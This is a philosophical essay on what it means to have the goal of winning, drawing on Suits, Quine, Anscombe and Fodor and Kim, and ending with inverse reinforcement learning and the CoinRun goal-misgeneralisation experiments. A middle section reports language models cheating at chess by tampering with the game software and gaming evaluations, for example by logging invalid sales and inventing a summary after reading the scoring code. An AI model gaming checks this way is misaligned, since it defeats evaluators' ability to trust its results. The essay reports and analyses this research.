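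A game also has constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the prelusory goal. A golfer has to use a club and start from far away. A boxer needs his opponent to stay down for a count of ten but is not allowed to shoot him. Winning, which Suits calls the lusory goal, is reaching the prelusory goal using only permitted means. Players accept these restrictions because they make the game possible. Suits sums up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

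He illustrates this attitude with a conversation between two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C for a concert, and the quickest way is through B. He learns that B is perfectly safe but that a rule forbids passing through it, and he wants the rule repealed. Someone has evidently mistaken him for a runner in a race to C. Jones, who is in the race, wants to keep the rule. He has no particular interest in being at C, but he wants to get there without going through B, and before Robinson does.

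The rules make winning depend on how the player got to the end. Let $h$ be the whole history of play in a game $E$. Let $P_E(h)$ mean that $h$ ends with the prelusory goal achieved, and let $R_E(h)$ mean that the player broke no constitutive rule along the way. On Suits's analysis,

$$\text{win}_E(h) = P_E(h) \wedge R_E(h).$$

A success condition that depends only on the final state cannot distinguish between different ways of getting the ball into the hole, because they all end with the ball in the same place.

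Velleman's substantive objects differ slightly from Suits's prelusory goals. Checkmate is a substantive object, since its definition does not mention success. But the definition does depend on the rules, because a king is in checkmate only if no legal move saves it. Somebody can arrange the pieces that way in a shop window without playing chess, much as somebody in one of Suits's examples can pile up bridge tricks without playing bridge, but only the rules of chess make the arrangement a checkmate. In football, by contrast, a ball can be between two posts whether or not anybody has invented the game.

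A player can want to win above everything else without breaking the rules. In another of Suits's examples, a racing driver called Mario will be disqualified if he leaves the track. When a child crawls in front of his car, he runs the child over and finishes the race. Suits says Mario has done something terrible but has not stopped playing. On this view, he would have stopped playing if he had cut across the infield to get ahead, even though nobody would have been hurt.

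### Whether a cheat can win

Suits concludes that a player who reaches the prelusory goal by forbidden means has not won. In an earlier paper, which Wolf-Root (2018) quotes in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, he made the stronger claim that nobody can really win a game without playing it, or really play it without obeying its rules.

Many people find it hard to believe that someone who cheats cannot win a game, or even play it. The philosopher Craig Lehman gave the example of Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher who many fans believed threw an illegal pitch called the spitball. Even if the fans were right, it would be absurd to conclude that Perry never won a game of baseball, or that nobody played baseball when he was pitching.

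MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, accepts Suits's claim for chess but rejects it for sports such as football. The rules of chess specify exactly which moves a player may make. An illegal knight move is therefore void, like an invalid will, and is no evidence of how well someone plays chess. In football, a defender who holds back a faster opponent has done something illegitimate, but the foul is part of the match and the rules provide a penalty for it. Referees try to make up for the damage, but they sometimes miss a foul, and a team can win because of it. MacRae thinks people who say cheats never win are using "win" as a term of praise.

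Suits had already made an exception for rules with a fixed penalty, noting that a hockey player may be tactically right to break one. MacRae's objection is still serious, because a cheat tries to escape the penalty altogether, and Suits's exception does not obviously cover that.

Wolf-Root defends a weaker version of the claim. Suits defined what it is to play, so a golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre with her foot is not playing golf at that moment, but she may be playing before and after it. On this view, Perry can still have had a career as a player. The definition alone also does not settle whether a player who cheated once in a match can win it. If the golfer nudges her ball all the way round the course, Wolf-Root accepts that she never played.

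The philosopher Michael Ridge had objected with a case from tournament chess, where two illegal moves lose the game. A player who opens with two of them loses rating points, so it seems he must have played the game he lost. Wolf-Root answers that the chess federation may simply be recording a loss for a game that was never played. A sprinter who never arrives at the stadium also "loses" her heat without running it.

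*The Goal Triad in Games* (Kobiela, 2016) treats being declared the winner by officials as a third goal, the institutional goal. "To win" can mean this, or it can mean reaching the prelusory goal by permitted means, which is Suits's sense. In 1980 officials declared Rosie Ruiz the women's winner of the Boston Marathon, then disqualified her because she could not have run the whole course. For a short time she had achieved the institutional goal without winning in Suits's sense.

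Kobiela applies the same scheme to single goals in football:

| What happened | Ball over the line | By permitted means | Referee gave the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goal | yes | yes | yes |
| A handball that the referee saw | yes | no | no |
| Diego Maradona's handball at the 1986 World Cup | yes | no | yes |
| England's disallowed goal against Germany in 2010 | yes | yes | no |
| A shot that the referee wrongly thought had gone in | no | no | yes |

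A player who wants to win might care about any of the three columns. In most matches they agree, so her play won't show which. Much of the disagreement about cheats also seems to be about which column the word "win" refers to. Maradona's team got the goal in the third sense but not in the second. Anyone who says that a player's goal is winning should be ready to say which sense they mean, at least if the player has a chance to cheat.

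### Wanting to win for one evening

Even somebody who wants to win fairly may not want it for long. In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who builds on Suits, distinguishes the goal of a game, which is what a player aims at during the game, from the purpose of playing it, which is her reason for playing.

A player's goal and purpose can be the same, as for an Olympic sprinter who just wants to win. They can also be linked, as for a pole vaulter who wants the fame that comes with winning. But when Nguyen plays a party game with his friends, his goal is to win and his purpose is to have fun. He has to try to win to have fun, though he can have just as much fun if he loses. If he plays charades so aggressively that everyone else is miserable, he may win, but he has failed in his purpose.

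People ordinarily choose means to reach an end they want, but a player like this chooses the end because he wants to spend the evening on the means. Nguyen calls such ends disposable. The player adopts one when the game begins, lets it govern his attention and choices, and drops it when the game is over. By contrast, Nguyen says he could change his concern for art or philosophy only slowly, if at all. He also points out that he does not go to the basketball court after hours with a ladder to pass the ball through the hoop, since doing so is worth nothing to him outside the game.

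Velleman makes a related point about a chess player who wants to lose, perhaps because her opponent is a sensitive eight-year-old. To lose, she has to stay in the game, which means pursuing its object, however insincerely. If she moves her pieces aimlessly, the child can fairly complain that she isn't playing any more. Suits calls such people triflers, as The Marginalian (2026) recounts. They recognise the rules of a game but not its goal, whereas cheats recognise the goal but not the rules.

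Suppose the woman who plays chess and football has a brother who also plays both, and they both always try hard to win. She wants to be a winner, and he wants an absorbing contest. This difference doesn't show in how they play, but it does show in what they do between matches. If an opponent doesn't turn up and the chess club awards a win by default, she is pleased, while he looks for someone else to play. Given a choice of opponents, she prefers people she can beat, and he prefers people who might beat him. After a narrow defeat, he may say it was his best game in months.

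The brother's lasting goal, which covers both games, is to have good contests. Each time he plays, it gives him a temporary goal of winning, much as the objective generator gives its agent a new objective in each environment. He is trying to win while he is on the football pitch, but that doesn't mean he cares about winning for the rest of the week. His sister also wants to win whatever she is playing, and she wants her life to contain a lot of wins as well, so "her goal is to win" could describe either desire.

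### Language models told to win at chess

In early 2025, four researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked several language models to win at chess. Fortune (2025) reports that the models played black against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and entered their moves by sending commands to a computer. Some of them cheated, either by getting outside help with their moves or by interfering with the software that ran the game.

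Two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tried to cheat without any prompting from the researchers. According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent, over hundreds of trials. Only o1-preview won by cheating, in 6 per cent of its games. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* adds that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to cheat only after the researchers nudged them with further prompts.

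The models could write out their reasoning before each move. In a losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", according to a passage quoted on the blog Schneier on Security (*Entries Tagged "chess"*). It then tampered with the game, and its opponent resigned.

By Suits's standard, o1-preview did not win that game. MacRae would presumably agree, since he accepts the standard for chess. But the model's note suggests that it had set aside the lusory goal before it cheated, although a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour. The model treated the rules of chess as Smith treats the rule about B, as an obstacle to something he wants for other reasons. It is harder to say whether the model misunderstood the task. Most people who ask for a win at chess take the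 rules for granted, but the instruction to win did not settle whether the model was playing the game at all.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains the cheating as a conflict between a goal and the permitted means of reaching it. The models had to win, they could not win legally, and cheating served their objective. This explanation assumes that cheating could achieve the objective. The objective could have been a winning position on the board, which is close to Suits's prelusory goal, or an official result in the model's favour, which is Kobiela's institutional goal.

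The chess study does not let us determine whether the models pursued the position or the result. The same software held the position and determined the result, so a model that changed one could expect to change the other. Models that got outside help with their moves could still have reached a real checkmate. That would fit an interest in the position, but the software would also have counted it as a win.

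A better experiment would separate reaching a won position from having the software record a win. It could offer a losing model a way to do each without the other. Another version could state that a win counts only if every move is legal. A model that had cheated only because it read the instruction too loosely should then stop.

Later work has come closer to separating success from the record of success, though not in chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard the chess test as a toy setting and use eight others. They define specification gaming as doing something that developers or users did not intend but that scores highly in an evaluation. Every leading model they tested did this at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did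 it least.

In one setting, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but it can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In another, it has to summarise an article, but the file is empty, and an automatic check looks only at the answer's format. In one such run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code and invented a summary. This could only look like success, because there was no article to summarise.

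A multiple-choice setting separates the two even more cleanly. The researchers tell the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, so a model that picks it gives up correctness for a higher score. One objection is that a remark about points sounds like an instruction, so the model may only be trying to please whoever wrote it. This objection is weaker where the researchers explicitly told models not to exploit the flaw, because that reduced the gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

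Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. The researchers suggest that the coding increase may be larger because much of the training was on coding. If so, the models may have learned habits of exploiting code at least as much as a general goal of scoring well. But some of the models were too weak before this training to exploit the harder settings at all, so part of the increase may come from greater skill.

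## When different objectives are cases of one goal

Suppose a model exploits a flawed coding test and later picks a wrong answer for extra points. It might be trying to get a high score both times, or it might have learned two unrelated tricks. The same question arises about the woman who wants checkmate on Friday and goals on Saturday. Her two objectives could be cases of one goal because of what she wants, because of how each relates to a further end, or because they are similar enough that someone who has seen one could predict the other.

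### Wanting a win and wanting checkmate

Someone who says "I want a sloop" may have a particular boat in mind. Or she may just want what Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, called "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the first kind of wanting relational and the second notional. Philosophers now usually call them *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about the statement"). If $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$ such that", the relational version is

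$$\exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop} \wedge \text{I want } x)$$

and the notional version is

$$\text{I wish that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop} \wedge \text{I have } x).$$

Quine thought verbs like "want" have two senses. Cohen (2008) remarks in his lecture notes that, in logical notation, the two seem to differ only in where the $\exists$ ("there exists") appears. In the notional sense it appears inside the wish, so I can want a sloop even if nobody has ever built one.

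Another of Quine's examples is more like the goal of winning. Witold wishes for a president. He may want a particular person to be president, or he may only want his country to have one, whoever that is.

Let $x$ now stand for a possible outcome of the game someone is playing. "She is trying to win" can mean

$$\exists x\,(x \text{ counts as winning} \wedge \text{she strives for } x)$$

or

$$\text{she strives that } \exists x\,(x \text{ counts as winning} \wedge x \text{ happens}).$$

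A chess player who wants to trap the king for its own sake fits the relational version, because she is striving for checkmate and checkmate counts as winning. She needn't know or care that it does. To fit the notional version, she has to want to win, whatever counts as winning. Most players fit both, since they want to win, know the rules and therefore want checkmate.

The relational version is easy to satisfy, as one of Quine's stories helps to show. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. He has also seen a respected, grey-haired man at the beach and is sure that this man is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. On Quine's account, a relational belief is about the man himself, however Ralph thinks of him, so Ralph can believe of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, without being illogical.

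Suppose a boy playing chess with his little sister likes trapping kings but thinks that whoever captures the most pieces wins. He wants her to win, so he lets her take his pieces and tries to trap her king for fun. He is trying to achieve checkmate, which would win him the game, even though he is trying not to win.

In the relational sense, any agent that steers towards checkmate in chess and a higher score in football is trying to win at both, even if an objective generator supplied the two objectives and the agent takes no interest in what they have in common. The commenter who insisted in 2022 that winning was the agent's goal was almost certainly right in this sense. But the relational sense doesn't unite the two objectives, so a single want that covers both games has to be notional.

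Quine allowed descriptions of notional attitudes even for animals. He said we can describe a mouse's fear of a cat by an English sentence that the mouse fears is true, although the mouse knows no English. He thought this "a little like describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise". So a chess program's lack of any idea of winning may not rule out describing it as wanting something notionally. Quine also admitted that the line between creatures that strive for something and those that don't quite do so is vague.

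### The antichess test

Antichess, where players try to lose their pieces, can separate the two kinds of wanting. The king has no special status, so there is no check or checkmate, and a player can capture it like any other piece.

Suppose White opens a game of antichess by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares. Black, who wants to win, might reply by moving the pawn in front of her queen's knight two squares, where the rules force White's bishop to take it. She then has one piece fewer to get rid of, whereas in ordinary chess she would have lost a pawn for nothing.

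A player who only wants to trap the king would keep moving her queen and knights towards it, as far as the compulsory captures allow. The game no longer has checkmate, but she can still chase the king into a corner. Capturing it would help White, because losing pieces brings White closer to winning.

The test can mislead, because a strong chess player may want very much to win at antichess and still protect her queen from years of habit. Her reactions would be better evidence than her first few games. If she groans when she notices that her queen is safe, she probably wants to win and is playing badly.

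Giving the pieces away is not conclusive either, since a player with an objective generator that reads the rules would do the same. The test rules out a fixed desire for checkmate, but it can't show that the player is acting on a desire to win.

There is also a player who wants to win at chess, cares about no other game, and regards antichess as a silly way to spend an evening. She won't hunt the king, and she won't try hard to lose her pieces. Her desire is notional about the outcome, since any way of winning at chess would please her, but it is relational about the game:

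$$\exists E\,[\text{she strives that } \exists x\,(x \text{ wins } E \wedge x \text{ happens})].$$

Here $E$ is chess. For chess and football to share a goal, the game has to go inside the desire as well:

$$\text{she strives that, whatever game } E \text{ she plays, } \exists x\,(x \text{ wins } E \wedge x \text{ happens}).$$

"She wants to win" is therefore ambiguous about both how she is willing to win and what she wants to win at. A person can be open to many ways of winning but care about winning at only one thing.

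Quine would have distrusted an account that unites goals by their content. He called such contents "creatures of darkness" because nobody has a clear rule for when two of them are the same. The class of unicorns and the class of griffins are identical, since both are empty, but a person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. Anyone who says that two objectives are cases of one goal because they share a content therefore needs a rule for telling whether contents are the same.

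Without a rule for telling goals apart, we can often do it by imagining a case in which they would lead to different actions. To find out which animal the man is hunting, we can ask what he would do if a griffin walked past. Wanting to win and wanting checkmate lead to nearly the same moves in ordinary chess, but not in antichess. This method is better at showing that two goals differ than that they are the same, because goals that lead to the same actions in every case anyone has thought of may lead to different ones in the next.

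### Why she moves the pawn

We can ask the player why she is doing what she is doing, instead of looking inside the desire. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) used the question "Why?" to pick out intentional actions. In her best-known example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, a man is working a pump. By moving his arm up and down, he is operating the pump, sending water up to a house, poisoning the people who live there and, he hopes, changing the regime. Each time we ask him "Why?", his answer gives the next description of what he is doing.

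The answers often give another description of the same action. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an action is intentional only under a description, so Oedipus can intentionally strike a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strike his father. Similarly, the boy who traps his sister's king intentionally gives checkmate and, with the same move, unintentionally wins.

If we ask a chess player why she is moving a pawn on the first turn, she may say that she wants to control the centre. This gives her pieces room to attack, and she wants to attack to give checkmate. If we ask why she wants to give checkmate, she will probably say that this is how you win at chess.

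Her last answer differs from the others because checkmate is itself a win, whereas control of the centre is a means to one. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds the same difference in Aristotle, who wrote about things that are "toward the end". Some of these cause the end, as a drug relieves pain. Others are constituents of it, meaning that their existence already counts as achieving all or part of the end.

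A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether a player could achieve the objective and still fail to win.

| Objective | Relation to winning | Could she achieve it and not win? |
|---|---|---|
| Control the centre of the board | means | yes |
| Keep possession of the ball | means | yes |
| Score a goal | part | yes, if the other side scores as many |
| Be ahead at the final whistle | what winning consists in | no |
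| Checkmate the king | what winning consists in | no |

A team that holds a one-goal lead until the final whistle has won the match. Holding the lead for the next minute is only a means to winning, and the team might do better to try to score again.

The commenter who defended "winning" in 2022 said that it leads to different short-term objectives in chess and in football. This phrase confuses means to winning with cases of winning. Controlling the centre and keeping possession are means, and it is no surprise that they differ, just as a woman with one destination may walk in the sun and take the bus in the rain. Checkmate in chess and a higher score in football are cases of winning, not short-term steps towards it. It is harder to explain why both count as winning, since neither is a means to some third thing that both games produce.

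One answer is that different objectives are cases of one goal when each specifies the same end. Suppose a man wants to celebrate his friend's birthday. Before he can look for means, he has to decide what the celebration will be. If he settles on a dinner, the dinner will be the celebration, not the cause of a later one. Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) states the general claim in its title. Wiggins attributes to Aristotle the view that discovering and specifying an end is partly an intellectual problem. Richardson's *Specifying ends* (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends, and as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to looking for means.

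At the least, whatever satisfies the specified end should also satisfy the original one. If $W$ is the set of outcomes that count as winning at the game in progress, and $C$ is the set of games that end with her opponent in checkmate, then $C \subset W$. $C$ is smaller than $W$ even within chess, because an opponent may resign or run out of time. Controlling the centre does not have this relation to winning, since she loses many games in which she controls the centre.

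The rules of chess and football specify what counts as winning. The man who resolved to win at life has to specify this himself, which raises a serious objection. If he may decide that winning means keeping his socks dry, any objective can become a case of winning, and the claim that two objectives share a goal has no content. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. This is difficult because her other ends bear on how she should specify this one, and they may conflict. Richardson develops an answer from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom.

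Anscombe offers a more modest check. She holds that a man does one thing in order that another should happen only if he can't keep that intention while admitting that the first will prevent the second. If the man with the dry socks agrees that they will not make his life a success but goes on avoiding puddles, he was not avoiding them in order to succeed. The same check applies to a chess player who is told that attacking the king will not win her a game of antichess. The antichess test applies Anscombe's condition to moves instead of words, so the two accounts agree about this player.

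Suppose a woman plays chess to pay the rent and football to make her teammates happy. Asked why she wants checkmate or a goal, she answers "to win" both times. But if we ask why she wants to win, her answers differ. Anscombe criticized one of Aristotle's arguments for a single final end on similar grounds. Even if every series of answers stops somewhere, it doesn't follow that they all stop at the same place. In Quine's terms, the mistake is to move an existential quantifier ($\exists$) from the inside of a statement to the outside. The woman has a final goal in each game, but it may not be the same one.

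It seems best to say that she tries to win at both games, but that winning is not her final goal in either. A woman for whom both series stop at "to win" has more of a single goal than she does. Few players ask themselves these questions, and during a match they mostly think about the bishop or the ball. Richardson discusses sceptics who suspect, for this kind of reason, that an ultimate end is a philosopher's invention. But a player only needs to be able to answer the questions if somebody asks.

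A shared end also may not help her choose between its constituents. If her chess and football finals clash, winning either would satisfy the general goal of winning, so that goal gives her no basis for choosing which to attend. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, raises this kind of difficulty in a reply to Wiggins, and sees it as an advantage of his own reading of Aristotle that it avoids radical incommensurability, the lack of any common measure for comparing ends. One can accept the difficulty without giving up the shared end. A father whose two children have concerts on the same evening still wants to support his children, even though he can't decide which concert to attend from that goal alone.

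### Whether winning is a kind

So far, different objectives have counted as one goal because of the player's own point of view. A scientist might not care about that and ask only whether "trying to win" is a useful category, in that it supports general claims about everyone it covers.

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that a category can be useful in this way even if its members are physically nothing alike. His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If worn coins and new ones buy the same amount, people spend the worn ones and hoard the new. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be an enormous list of alternatives. Fodor thought such a list could match a category of physics only by a cosmic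 accident.

Fodor called categories that appear in scientific laws natural kinds. A description can be true of many things without picking out a natural kind. For example, no law applies to things because they have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Joining two kinds with "or" doesn't normally make a third. It is a law that friction causes heat, and a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, but Fodor did not think it was a law that friction or sunlight on plants causes heat or carbohydrates. Money does count as a natural kind, because a single law covers both wampum and cheques.

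Trying to win is arguably like money, in that it takes many physical forms but we can still generalize about it. For example, people who are trying to win and are well ahead prefer play that is unlikely to produce surprises. A chess player who is a queen up exchanges pieces, and a football team that is a goal up takes the ball into the corner and keeps it there. A description of the movements would not reveal what they have in common. The generalization has exceptions, such as a tired footballer who loses the ball. Fodor expected generalizations outside basic physics to have exceptions, and thought that lower-level sciences would explain them. He pointed out that if economists had a separate category for every physical form of money, they could say nothing about money in general. Someone with a separate theory for each game would likewise be unable to generalize about winning.

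Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, thought that anyone who stresses how varied the members of a category are should worry about whether it is a category at all. He compared such categories to jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that every one is green, and then learn from their records that all the pieces were jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, so "jade is green" was never well confirmed.

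Kim also argued that we could otherwise establish the color of nephrite, or of elephants, by looking at jadeite. Suppose that seeing many green pieces of jadeite confirmed "everything that is jadeite or $H$ is green", where $H$ can be anything. That statement implies that every $H$ is green, and $H$ could be nephrite or elephants.

Kim applied the comparison to pain. Philosophers who agree with Fodor often say that pain is one state in human brains, another in reptiles and perhaps another in Martians. Kim asked why, in that case, pain isn't like jade. If we found that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, the reason would lie in how human brains work, so we would have no reason to expect the same of Martians. He concluded that psychology might have to become a set of separate theories, one for each type of physical structure.

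An observer who watches a woman play a thousand games of chess could decide that her goal is "checkmate at chess, wet socks at football". Every game fits this description, but the games don't confirm it, because they give us no reason to expect her to try to get her socks wet when she plays football. The games also fit "checkmate at chess, more goals than the other side at football", and taken by themselves they support it no better. To prefer the second description, we need some reason to think that its two halves belong together.

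Kim accepts that we can generalize across a category described with "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but an observer who has seen only African emeralds can still expect the others to be green, because emeralds are alike in what makes them green. Whether chess and football are like emeralds from two continents or like jadeite and nephrite depends, for Kim, on what produces the behavior. If the woman studies chess and plays football because of the same ambition, we can learn about her football from her chess. The two activities could have different causes even in one brain, since Kim allows that a single system might produce the same state by different mechanisms.

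A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that half of the people who play both games try hard to win at chess, and half try hard at football. Let $q$ be the probability that the woman has one ambition covering both games, so that she tries hard at both or at neither. Otherwise, her chess tells us nothing about her football. Once we have seen her try hard at chess, the probability that she will try hard at football is

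$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q).$$

If $q$ is 0, the probability is still one half, as with the jade. If $q$ is 1, it is 1, as with the emeralds. If $q$ is 0.4, it is 0.7. Watching more games of chess makes us surer that she tries hard at chess, but it doesn't change $q$, so the probability stays at 0.7. To learn about $q$, we would have to see her play something else or find out how other people who play both behave.

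Fodor had partly anticipated Kim's challenge. Any two things, however different physically, have indefinitely many properties in common, and he saw no reason why some of those shouldn't support general laws. This leaves open how an observer could tell which ones do. In his 1997 reply to Kim, Fodor wrote that only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains. Loewer, in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes the remark and argues that Fodor's position, read as a claim about the structure of the world, is immensely implausible. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, thinks Kim is mistaken.

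A common origin can sometimes justify a prediction even when there is no common mechanism. The robot that plays chess and football uses a separate program for each, and neither program affects the other. But an observer who knows that one engineer wrote both to the same brief can watch the robot play chess and make a reasonable guess about how it will play football. Wampum and dollar bills are a similar case, since people use both to solve the problem of how to trade. Jadeite and nephrite, by contrast, have no such shared history that would make them the same color. So Kim seems right that a list of objectives doesn't support predictions by itself, but a shared mechanism isn't the only thing that can connect the objectives in a way that does.

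This still assumes that every game can be won. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look at board games, card games and ball games and see whether they had any one thing in common. He expected them to find only overlapping similarities, like the build, eyes and walk that recur in a family without everyone having all of them. Winning was one of the features he considered. Patience has no opponent to beat, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it isn't winning or losing. Suits thought that all games do have something in common, namely unnecessary obstacles, but a game can have those without having a winner.

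If Wittgenstein was right, we should be able to predict less from someone's chess about how she will play another game the less that game resembles chess. We can predict quite a lot about how she will play draughts, where she again has one opponent and takes turns. Patience, which has no opponent, is harder to predict. She may never play it if she plays chess to be better than somebody, but she may play it for hours if what she likes about chess is finishing what she starts.

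## Inferring one goal from behaviour in several environments

The woman's friends watched her play chess and football and decided that she likes to win. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. They start with behaviour and look for a reward function that would make it optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. The inverse method is useful when somebody can do a task but can't easily say what she is trying to achieve. A skilled driver may find it easier to drive for an hour than to write down how much she cares about speed, comfort and keeping her distance from other cars.

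### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer knows exactly how an environment works and sees an agent's whole policy $\pi$ there. The agent gets a reward $R(s)$ for arriving in each state $s$, and it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step it has to wait. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, showed that $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

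$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, under the policy and under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inequality means that the agent could never gain by taking action $a$ once and then going back to its policy. Every reward function that satisfies the inequality is a candidate for what the agent wants, and there may be infinitely many.

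One candidate is always a reward of zero in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent with a constant reward can follow any policy at all, including the one the observer saw. No behaviour can therefore rule out the possibility that the agent wants nothing. (Whether behaviour is goal-directed in the first place is a separate question, for which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure.)

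Changing the units of reward makes no difference either. A player who values a win at 1, a draw at ½ and a loss at 0 plays exactly like one who values them at 10, 5 and 0, or at 1, 0 and −1.

A less obvious change is possible if rewards attach to moves between states. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a long run that starts in $s_0$, nearly all the additions cancel:

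$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The additions cancel out along any route, leaving a total that depends only on where the agent starts, so they can't favour one policy over another. If a footballer got a bonus of this kind for moving the ball upfield, her best play would be the same with or without it, so an observer couldn't detect the bonus from that play.

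### A corridor with a coin

These changes matter little to someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do, but they matter more when two goals lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with a coin on the square at the right end. It steps right twice and takes the coin. Its goal may be to get the coin, or it may be to go right whenever it can. An observer who starts out thinking these two goals equally likely will still think so after a thousand runs, because both predict every step.

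The observer can learn more by moving the coin to the left end. An agent that wants the coin will now step left, and one whose goal is to go right will step right. Suppose either kind takes a wrong step one time in ten. If the agent steps left, the odds that it wants the coin rise from even to 9 to 1.

If the coin is one square short of the right end, an agent that goes right will land on it anyway, and if the run then stops, the observer can't tell whether the agent was after the coin. Even with the coin at the left end, the observer can't distinguish an agent that wants to reach the right-hand wall from one that always goes right, because both will step right. To tell them apart, the observer can replace the wall with one that the agent can walk through.

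| Environment | Wants the coin | Goes right | Wants the right-hand wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end | right | right | right |
| Coin at the left end | left | right | right |
| Coin at the left end, passable wall | left | right, through the wall | right, then stops at the wall |

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known early experiment with CoinRun, a video game that is essentially this corridor with obstacles. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and other hazards to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in random places.

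The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward function correctly rewarded only the coin, but the agent had no reason in the training levels to distinguish the coin from the right end.

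Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent with the passable wall. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests that it was going right rather than seeking the wall. But the network has a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was standing against the wall, and they didn't change noticeably when a coin was present. So within one agent, the part that chose the moves and the critic seemed to rely on different substitutes for the coin.

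Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude program that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The researchers thought the small difference might come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

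Later work has mostly supported the suggestion from the corridor example that varying the coin's position fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising it in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But some tasks need more variation than others. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

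*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a little variety may not be enough. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is at the right end of 99 corridors and the left end of one. An agent that always goes right earns 0.99 on average, and training that accepts anything within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop there. The paper instead considers training against an adversary that chooses the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent always goes right, the adversary would choose the corridor with the coin on the left, where the shortfall is 1.

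They prove that an agent whose worst shortfall is close to the minimum will do well under any mixture of the available environments. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that designers can train the agent in the revealing environments and that the reward is correct there. The adversary can only test the agent in environments it can create, so one that can only move a coin along a corridor can't reveal how the agent would act with a chessboard.

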